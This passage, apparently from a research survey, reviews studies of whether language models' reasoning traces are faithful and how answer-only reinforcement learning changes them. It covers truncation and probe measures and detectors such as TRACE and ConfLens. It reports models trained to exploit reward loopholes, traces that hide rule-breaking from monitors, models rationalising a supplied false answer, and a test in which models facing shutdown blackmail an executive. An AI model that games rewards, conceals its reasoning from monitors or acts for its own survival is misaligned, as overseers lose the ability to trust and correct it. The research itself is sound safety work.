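Interfering with a trace tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, so most of the science answers were effectively settled before the trace began.

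Researchers also planted mistakes in reasoning traces. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct share of the population with at least four is 7.2%. After another model changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the original model continued from the mistake, got 6%, and picked a wrong option. The model was clearly using the trace to reach its answer.

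Lanham and colleagues do not equate post-hoc reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, and Bürger and colleagues' results on medical diagnosis show that an answer can depend on a trace that is far from complete. Dependence on the trace also wasn't a good guide to how much the trace improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than those in any other question set except algebra.

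Yu and colleagues turned truncation into a score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), which they use to follow how reasoning changes during RLVR. Take a trace of *T* tokens. After the first *k* tokens, force the model to answer and record pₖ, the probability it gives to the answer it eventually reached. Then compare each pₖ with p_T, the probability after the full trace, and average the differences:

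CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has just two outcomes, the final answer or anything else. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The formula is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a two-outcome distribution.

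The table shows two invented traces, each cut at five points instead of at every token. In the first row for trace A, p is 0.1 and p_T is 0.95, so the divergence is H(0.525) − (H(0.1) + H(0.95))/2 = 0.998 − 0.378 = 0.620.

| Share of the trace kept | Trace A: probability of final answer | Trace A: divergence | Trace B: probability of final answer | Trace B: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.620 | 0.90 | 0.0066 |
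| 40% | 0.20 | 0.480 | 0.92 | 0.0027 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.281 | 0.94 | 0.0003 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.039 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **Average (CIR)** | | **0.284** | | **0.002** |

Over the course of trace A, the model's confidence in its answer rose from uncertain to nearly certain. In trace B, the model was already 90% confident after a fifth of the text and would have given the same answer without the rest. CIR alone does not show why its confidence was so high. The model may have recalled the answer, taken it from a hint, or done an easy sum correctly at once.

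A high CIR is not evidence that the reasoning is sound, since a model that actually got its answer by striking out the sixes in 16/64 could score well. Because the CIR is an average, extra checking can also lower it. Suppose the decisive step comes in the first half of a trace and the rest is checking, giving probabilities of 0.1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The CIR is 0.124, and five more steps of checking would halve it to 0.062, although the answer would depend on the decisive step as much as before.

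Yu and colleagues pair CIR with a second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which concerns the reader instead of the model. They delete every occurrence of the final answer from the trace and ask a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier's two answers match and 0 if they differ. A vague trace such as "apply the operations in order" fails because the verifier may solve the question unaided when it can see it, but can't work out the answer from the trace alone.

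SR is deliberately lenient, so a trace can pass with steps missing. It also doesn't test for rationalisation. If a model recalls that 16/64 is 1/4 and then writes out the division by 16, a verifier can recover the answer from the division alone, so SR should be 1. CIR should be close to zero, because the model had already recalled the answer before writing the division.

### Does dependence on the trace track faithfulness?

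Angdembay and colleagues tested some measures of this kind on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 reasoning traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. One measure deletes a single step at a time and records how far the probability of the answer moves, on the theory that it should move more when the trace is faithful. The researchers scored this measure by AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

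The measure scored 0.349, so reversing its predictions would have given a better result. A second measure, more similar to CIR, tracks how much the answer probabilities shift from one cutting point to the next, and it scored 0.374. These figures come from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the study did not test CIR itself.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can rebuild a missing step, so deleting the step changes little. A rationalisation may work only when every step is present, because the model couldn't have reached the answer on its own. On this account, the measure shows how much an answer depends on the written reasoning, and an answer can depend on a rationalisation as much as on an honest derivation.

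The labels may also be unreliable. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can only judge plausibility applies to the people who labelled these traces, and they probably knew which answers were right. The measure was also backwards on the hinted traces described above, which no human had labelled, scoring 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for the other. But the honest traces in that comparison all came from problems the models could solve without help, where deleting a step should matter least. The result therefore supports the explanation more than it confirms that the measure is backwards in general.

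Wrong answers are a bigger problem for these detectors. In FaithCoT-Bench, 69% of the unfaithful traces end in a wrong answer. When the answer was wrong, none of the automatic measures detectably beat chance at separating faithful traces from unfaithful ones. A language model that read the traces did better, but its AUROC fell from 0.830 on right answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

### When does the model commit to its answer?

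Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed TRACE to detect reward hacking (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*). They reasoned that exploiting a loophole in the reward is usually easier than solving the problem, so a model that does this should be able to earn its reward after very little of its trace. TRACE cuts a trace at several points, forces the model to answer at each, and plots the average reward against the share of the trace kept. A genuine solution earns little reward until near the end, whereas a shortcut earns a lot from the start, which makes the area under the curve large. TRACE flags a response if this area exceeds the average for the model before training.

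To test it, the researchers trained models to cheat. In one set of mathematics problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the program that checked answers accepted any negative number, so models learned to solve the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result.

TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 with the ID loophole and a 3-billion-parameter model, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces levelled off at about 0.7. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, and a perfect score is 1. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE stayed at 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the traces stayed below 0.1. TRACE could also help find unknown loopholes. When the researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model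 to compare the groups, the model correctly identified the ID numbers as the loophole.

TRACE requires knowing what earns the reward and sampling several answers at every cut. ConfLens, a method introduced by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, requires neither. After each step of the trace, they insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, then measure the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. The entropy is 2 bits if the model spreads its probability evenly over four tokens, but about 0.24 bits if it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. Low entropy means that the model has committed to an answer, whatever that answer is. ConfLens uses negative entropy as its confidence score and measures the area under the confidence curve, as TRACE does for reward.

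Zhang and colleagues used three shortcut settings:

- **Explicit hint:** the prompt begins by saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is such-and-such.
- **Implicit hint:** the model trains on prompts that contain the answer without saying so, for instance as the question's index number.
- **Reward bias:** the model trains with a faulty checker, which accepts any multiple of 5 in mathematics, or any solution containing a "2" in programming.

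A trace counted as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or fault in place and failed once it was removed. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The text-only judge is GPT-4o, which has no AUROC because it gave verdicts instead of graded scores.

| Task and setting | Text-only judge: F1 | TRACE: AUROC | TRACE: F1 | ConfLens: AUROC | ConfLens: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.641 | 0.702 | 0.658 | 0.784 | 0.732 |
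| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.622 | 0.923 | 0.902 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, reward bias | 0.602 | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.928 | 0.906 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.626 | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.384 | 0.708 | 0.658 | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Code, reward bias | 0.522 | 0.759 | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.796 |

ConfLens and TRACE perform about equally well on mathematics, and ConfLens is somewhat better on code. ConfLens is also much faster, taking 0.35 seconds per mathematics problem compared with 3.82 for TRACE. (The paper reports the AUROC for mathematics with reward bias as 0.928 in one place and 0.904 in another, but the ranking is the same with either value.) Results for two other models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, are broadly similar.

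Both methods work best when training taught the model the shortcut, and much less well when an untrained model simply defers to a professor. If half the traces used shortcuts, a detector that flagged every trace would have an F1 of 0.667, so none of the three methods is much use for explicit hints in code. The comparison also favours TRACE and ConfLens, because Zhang and colleagues chose the flagging threshold for each that worked best on a separate set of labelled examples. A developer who does not know what the shortcut is would have no such examples.

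These results seem to conflict with those of Angdembay and colleagues, who found that rationalised traces were more sensitive to interference. This is possibly because the models in Wang and colleagues' tests could still see the hint when forced to answer early, so they could get the answer from it at any point. Deleting one step from a finished argument also differs from stopping the argument early. Nobody has run both tests on the same traces, so these explanations are guesses.

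Early commitment also has innocent causes. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to write at length about easy problems will look as if it is cheating, and that multiple-choice questions let a model guess before it reasons. Both teams kept only hard problems in their mathematics tests, so their tests exclude most of the false alarms a detector would raise in ordinary use.

### Reading the model's activations

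A probe is a small program trained to predict something, such as a model's final answer, from the numbers inside the model as it runs. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 671B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a trace, they compared three predictions of the final answer: the probe's, the model's own when forced to answer, and one from another language model that could read only the text so far.

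On MMLU, a broad test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 traces from R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step. One question asked what the term "New World Order" had meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions began near chance and improved together, as expected if the model was working out the answer in writing.

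The same model can reason through hard questions but, on easy ones, write out reasoning that doesn't affect its answer. A detector based on early confidence would flag many of its easy answers. This is correct if the aim is to find text that made no difference to the answer, but it doesn't establish rationalisation, since the model may know the answer for good reasons. In that case, the trace is misleading mainly about how much doubt there was.

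Boppana and colleagues also found that some hesitation is genuine. Phrases that mark a change of direction, such as a sudden realisation or a reconsideration, were less than half as common per step in the confident traces. They could not show that particular phrases coincided with changes in the probe's confidence, so the finding applies to whole traces, not to each "wait" or "aha".

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to detect motivated responses, using only traces that did not mention the hint. A probe applied to the model's activations before it began writing predicted these responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace. A probe applied at the end did better than GPT-5-nano, though GPT-5-nano is a small model and so a weak baseline. In one of the models, Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the option the hint had favoured with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace,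 close to chance accuracy in the middle, and 95% accuracy near the end. The model seems to return to the hint just before it answers.

A probe's success shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it or that the probe works outside the setting that produced its training examples. Angdembay and colleagues tested the second point. They told seven models to justify a given answer, and probes could easily detect the resulting rationalisations. The same probes failed on traces that people had labelled as unfaithful. Probes trained on cases where a model responded to a hint without saying so did carry over, but only for some combinations of model and question type. Activations also do not always provide information beyond the text. When *Would this change your answer?* tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, tools for reading the model's internals gave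 no improvement over the transcript alone.

### Resampling the steps

When a trace is edited by hand, the model may treat the new sentence as out of place and ignore it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) let the model write the replacement instead. They have the model continue many times from just before a chosen sentence, and compare what happens when the new sentence means something different. If the model later brings back the deleted idea, they remove it again, and they count how many removals it takes before the idea stops reappearing.

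Macar and colleagues applied this method to a well-known test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail the executive, and their traces sometimes include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In four reasoning models, such statements stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and losing them had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The stated motive looks like a reason added to a decision that had other causes, though Macar and colleagues caution that a model could have such a motive even if the effects of particular sentences don't reveal it.

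They also found that edits written by hand to discourage blackmail barely changed how often it happened. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Tests that insert someone else's mistake into a trace, as Lanham and colleagues did, may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

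Resampling also complicates the usual reading of hint tests. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a 14-billion-parameter model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a trace that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They then moved the trace's opening sentences into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump. The word "Wait", which often marks second thoughts, appeared 30% less often in the hinted traces.

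The reasoning text carried the bias, since it also swayed a model that had never seen the hint. It might not have done so if the first model had fixed its answer at the outset and only justified it afterwards. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check. This is close to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people steer their search for evidence without noticing. Nudged reasoning fits less well with the finding that probes could predict a motivated response before the trace began, but those predictions were far from perfect and concerned other models. Models may settle some answers in advance and be nudged towards others as they reason.

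Resampling can also expose a bias that no single trace would reveal. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on the résumé. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such traces, but the kinds of statement that appeared, such as remarks that the candidate was overqualified, varied with the name. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men. Finding this took hundreds of traces for each résumé, so resampling is better suited to research than to checking every output.

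### What each test would miss

The definitions of the tests imply different results for different routes to an answer. The table gives the result to expect in each case.

| How the model reached its answer | Hint added and removed | Question reversed | Trace cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recalled the right answer, then wrote a derivation | Misses it, as there is no hint to remove | Misses it, as the answers are consistent | Catches it |
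| It copied a hint, then wrote a derivation | Catches it | Misses it, unless the hint forces a contradiction | Catches it while the hint is in the prompt |
| A hint nudged it one step at a time | Catches it | Misses it, unless the hint forces a contradiction | Likely to miss it, as confidence builds gradually |
| It leaned towards "yes" and chose facts to suit | Misses it | Catches it | Depends on how early the lean settles the answer |
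| It solved an easy problem at once, then described how | Raises no alarm | Raises no alarm | Raises a false alarm |

Combining tests should therefore help, and some evidence suggests it does. Wang and colleagues found that their text-reading model missed hints that gave the answer outright but could catch hints that took several steps of calculation to decode, because the policy had to do the decoding in its trace. Those multi-step shortcuts take the longest to produce the answer, so they are the hardest to detect with a test based on early answers. In Angdembay and colleagues' study of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, scores from a language-model judge and a probe were almost uncorrelated, and using both detected unfaithful traces slightly better than using the judge alone. That comparison used only 144 traces from one model.

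## What happens to reasoning when only the answer is rewarded?

Without a judge, an outcome reward shapes the policy's reasoning trace only indirectly. Training should strengthen good reasoning if the policy needs it to get answers right, but if the policy can get them right some other way, what it writes in the trace doesn't affect its reward.

### Forty puzzles

During RLVR, Yu and colleagues tracked how much the answer depends on the trace (CIR) and whether an outsider could recover the answer from the trace (SR). The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters that could follow instructions but had no previous RLVR training. The 40 tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises that software can score, and included rotating a grid of numbers, solving small sudokus and multiplying polynomials.

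CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, so cutting the trace short would usually have made little difference to the answer.

Many of the traces became vague rather than deceptive. On a task that applies a list of operations to a grid of numbers, the policy grew more accurate while its traces shrank to outlines that skipped the intermediate grids. For futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, it wrote only that the player "needs to solve the Futoshiki puzzle to find the correct numbers". On the same puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B, another model in the study, ended up writing the placeholder from its instructions, "reasoning process here". These traces hardly count as rationalisations because they don't justify anything, and a judge could easily mark them down. It is harder to predict whether the policy would respond by using its trace to work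 out the answer or by filling it with plausible steps.

To test whether the traces had helped, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, with no reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the policy that wrote out reasoning was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the one that didn't, but on the remaining tasks it was 18 points more accurate. For the first group, training had apparently improved the model's ability to answer directly, and the trace provided no measurable benefit.

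Tasks with a low CIR or SR before training tended to have a low one afterwards too, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can only strengthen traces that the policy already sometimes produces.

Across tasks, gains in accuracy correlated only weakly with CIR (0.17, which could easily be chance) and more strongly with SR (0.57). CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

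That threshold describes these 40 tasks and is not a general rule. When Yu and colleagues applied the same training to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

One of their own examples shows that these gains can include wrong reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. Before training, the model's trace described the two graphs in general terms and stopped. Afterwards, the trace was much longer and described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). This triangle also has an area of 4.5, so the answer was right, but the shape was wrong and two of its corners lie outside the region. An outsider could recover 4.5 from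 this trace, which is all that SR requires. It is still a false-positive solution, and an outcome reward would reinforce it.

### Sounder reasoning in competition mathematics

Wen and colleagues examined soundness directly, and their results are more favourable to answer-only training. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on mathematics. Earlier researchers had noticed that the base model catches up given enough attempts at each problem, and concluded that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were lucky. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning.

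They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was correct and a judge with 8 billion parameters accepted the reasoning. By this standard, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after Qwen2.5's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets, which the untrained model could already solve in a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics problems.

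An 8-billion-parameter judge makes mistakes, so Wen and colleagues had it check each trace several times, and they read some of the hardest cases themselves. The trained model still did well when a trace had to pass every check. The judge played no part in training, so the model could not learn its weaknesses. That makes the result easier to trust than Shu and colleagues' finding that traces improved on the same three qualities their judge had been rewarding.

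In their own training run, Wen and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

The algebra behind their proof explains why progress would slow at that point. In the earlier example, sound traces had an average advantage of +0.72 because unsound ones reached the right answer only 30% of the time. If that rate rises to 85% and nothing else changes, the advantage drops to +0.09. Wen and colleagues expected unsound reasoning to succeed less often as training went on. On the easier questions the opposite seems to have happened, because if nearly all answers are right and many traces are flawed, the flawed traces must be reaching the right answer too. An outcome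 reward then barely favours sound reasoning, and doesn't favour it at all if every attempt in a group is right. Mang and colleagues' Miracle Steps also came from a model trained this way.

### Guess and check

False positives persist in much stronger models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They looked for solutions that used searching, guessing or recall in place of the essential step the problem was meant to test. A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. Among correct answers, the share reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included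 as a weak reference.

The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of a sample of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. This reasoning holds for the sample, in which about a third of solutions were shortcuts, but false alarms could outnumber misses where shortcuts are rarer.

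Their definition of a shortcut also includes some sound reasoning. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried the primes nearby until a set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the solution is sound, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation and so the match proves the answer. As far as anyone can tell, it is also faithful, since the trace describes the search.

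Other cases are closer to rationalisation. A model asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope got stuck, produced the answer, a parabola, from memory, and added a two-line justification. Another solution stated that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, although the number equals 23² × 1867. Before assembling the panel, Ren and colleagues used a single model as the judge. It accepted the claim, but an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

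Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. With the strictest version of this instruction, flagged shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, which the models could seldom replace with a real derivation.

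Ren and colleagues suggest that RLVR teaches models to take these shortcuts, because guessing and checking sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. They offer this as a conjecture and did not train any models to test it. Their comparison of successive model versions fits it only loosely. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus line it fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. If outcome rewards encourage guessing, something else in the development of these models usually outweighs that effect.

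### Do models mention the hints they use?

Sound reasoning can still be unfaithful, so hint tests are also needed. The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested two models from early 2025. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Outcome-based training raised such rates modestly before they levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

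Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using six kinds of hint that each pointed to a wrong answer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate was 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had already given the hinted answer only 35.5%.

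These rates are much higher than those from early 2025, but much of the difference may come from the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly double its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion for what counted as acknowledging them was broader, and the provider may have updated the model. On identical traces, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% under one scoring method and 98.9% under another. Young also had no versions of these models from before reinforcement learning, so the results can't show what effect that training had.

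Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, compared models before and after training. They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of problem, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. At intervals, they tested whether a monitor, which was another language model, could tell from the reasoning trace that a hint had swayed the answer. Their monitorability score combines the share of swayed answers that the monitor caught with the share of other answers that it correctly did not flag. A perfect score is 1.

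| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The gains are averages over both models and several test sets. The first column uses the best result from the early period, which makes early training look better than it was because any peak is partly luck. Still, traces became more informative without any reward for it. The effect was far from universal. For example, training the larger model on science made it considerably harder to monitor on code.

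Xiong and colleagues then looked for the cause. Monitorability tended to be higher when the policy's word choice was more predictable, and when its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, went more to the prompt. It tended to be lower when the answer drew more on the trace. Since the hints were in the prompt, a policy that attends more to the prompt may simply be more likely to mention them. Xiong and colleagues warn that the reasoning could then be a "faithful-looking rationalization", with the answer depending mainly on the prompt.

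A second test gave more reassuring results. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the final answer changed with it. Versions of the larger model that scored well on monitorability usually scored well on this test too, though the relationship was less consistent for the smaller model. A model could pass by copying the last line of its trace, so passing is weak evidence that the earlier steps mattered.

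### When the answer check is faulty

So far, the reward has matched the task. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when it doesn't, using models with 20, 30 and 120 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went to outputs that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two equally good responses, and the reward favoured choosing the one from Gemini. In the third, the reward went to programs that passed some tests but failed at least one. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

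The models learned what the faulty rewards encouraged. On average, 87% of their outputs broke the instructions in the rewarded way, compared with 5% for the comparison models. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of these outputs. On the first task, the models mostly reasoned about how to stay within the word limit, then wrote outputs that could be three times too long. In some of the programming runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". These models mostly wrote as if they were following their instructions, whereas Howe and Carroll's model had twisted its principles to justify what it was doing.

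No judge scored the traces, so a trace can become misleading even if nobody rewards it for looking good. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a policy writes about what the prompt asks for, while training changes its output to suit the reward. To correct this, they had a language model describe what the reward seemed to favour, based on past attempts, and added the description to half the prompts in a new training run. The monitor then caught 85% of the violations but raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. The original failures may be unusually severe, since few real test suites reject programs for passing every test.

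### Why the results differ

The choice of task seems to explain much of the disagreement. When Yu and colleagues applied the same training and measures to MATH as to their 40 puzzles, both measures rose substantially. A small model can learn to rotate a grid of numbers without writing out any steps, but it probably can't solve a long competition problem that way. Wen and colleagues found the clearest gains on AIME, which consists of such competition problems.

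Harder training problems don't always produce better traces. When Xiong and colleagues trained their smaller model on problems it solved in at most half of its attempts, its average monitorability score ended at 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easier problems. The model also learned much less from the hard problems, whereas Yu and colleagues' model improved greatly on MATH. Traces may improve when a policy learns to solve problems that it can only solve in writing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's ability and its monitorability.

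The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Wen and colleagues measured whether the reasoning was sound, Yu and colleagues measured whether the answer depended on it, and Xiong and colleagues measured whether it revealed a hint. The trace that mistook a square for a triangle would count as a success on SR even though its reasoning was unsound.

The effect of model size is less clear. In Yu and colleagues' study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SR generally rose. But Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints, and Yan and Hewitt's largest model was about as hard to monitor as their smallest. Nobody appears to have measured CIR in the 32-billion-parameter model whose reasoning became sounder.

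A fair test of a judge reward therefore needs a second policy, trained on the same problems but rewarded only for its answers. That policy's reasoning may also become sounder on hard mathematics, so only improvement beyond that can be credited to the judge.

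## Does a reward for logic stop a model from justifying a supplied answer?

Rentschler and Roberts compared models trained with different rewards to see whether a judge can discourage "cheating", their word for rationalising an answer. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model from their baseline experiment on the same school-level word problems, but with the true answer in brackets after each question. In the test, they replaced the true answer with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset. A model that has learned to justify whatever answer it is given should then argue for the wrong one instead of working out the right one.

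### Three rewards

One policy earned its reward by matching the answer key, and another from a judge's response to "Is the answer correct?" For the third, the judge assessed whether the whole solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer was wrong. As elsewhere in RLME, the judge's probability of "YES" set the reward.

Policies trained with the answer key or the correctness question learned to rely heavily on the supplied answer, and they tended to justify the false answer supplied in the test. The policy trained with the logic question got over 80% of the problems right.

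Unsurprisingly, the correctness question did no better than the answer key. The judge saw the same problem text as the policy, including the note in brackets, so it could mark an answer by comparing two numbers. The judge in RLME's baseline experiment had no such help. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that have to assess correctness for themselves.

Under both of these rewards, copying the supplied answer earned more than deriving one. Suppose that half of the policy's attempts copy the answer and half derive one, and that 30% of the derivations are right. Copying earns 1 and deriving earns 0.3 on average, so their average advantages are +0.35 and −0.35. Even when 90% of the derivations are right, copying keeps an advantage of +0.05. Copying can never earn less on average than deriving, because the supplied answer is always correct during training.

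*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar dependence on more generous help. A model that always had a full worked solution in its training prompts scored 95.2% when tested with one and 33.6% without. A model that received solutions only after failing unaided scored 93.8% with a solution and 38.4% without. The scores without help are the better comparison, because it is easy to read an answer off a worked solution, and they differ by only 4.8 points.

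### 366 or 540

In one test problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer in its third than in its second. The total is 60 + 180 + 126 = 366, but the prompt gave 540 as the correct answer.

A policy trained without the logic question first calculated 366. It then wrote that the total "seems to be 540 based on the question's final answer", recalculated, and got 366 again. Finally, it gave a "correct calculation" that used 300 downloads for the third month instead of 126, and answered 540. The policy trained with the logic question did the arithmetic once and answered 366.

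Nothing in the problem supports the figure of 300, so this is clearly a rationalisation. It is also very easy to catch, because the trace includes the source of 540, and even a reader who had never seen the prompt would notice 126 change to 300. The trace may even be a fairly faithful record of a model that calculated one total and then changed a step to reach another. A more worrying trace would have 300 in the third month from the start, with a plausible reason for it. Rentschler and Roberts don't report how often the cheating was as obvious as it is here, so it's hard to know whether their judge would have discouraged less obvious rationalisations.

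Neither policy pointed out, as a careful person would, that the calculation gives 366, the prompt gives 540, and one of them must be wrong. The real fault is the invented 300, since it isn't unreasonable to give some weight to an answer the prompt labelled as correct.

### Was it the logic question?

Unlike the other two rewards, the logic question is about the reasoning and does not reward the policy for matching the supplied answer. Either difference could explain the result, because the experiment covers only two of the four possible combinations.

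| | No question about logic | Question about logic |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the supplied answer pays | Policy tends to justify the false answer | No experiment |
| Matching the supplied answer doesn't pay | No experiment | Over 80% correct |

The most useful control would fill the bottom-left cell, for example by asking the judge only whether the solution is clearly laid out and changing nothing else. If a policy trained this way also resisted false answers, the cause would be the lack of a reward for copying, not the question about logic. Another option is to keep the answer key but make half of the supplied answers false during training, so that copying often fails. The top-right cell matters more in practice, because a developer who has an answer key will probably want to use it. Multiplying the answer score by the judge's logic score would show whether the question still helps when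 copying is rewarded.

Even in the bottom-right cell, the judge could see the supplied answer. A judge this small (4 billion parameters) may have favoured solutions that matched the answer, despite being instructed not to.

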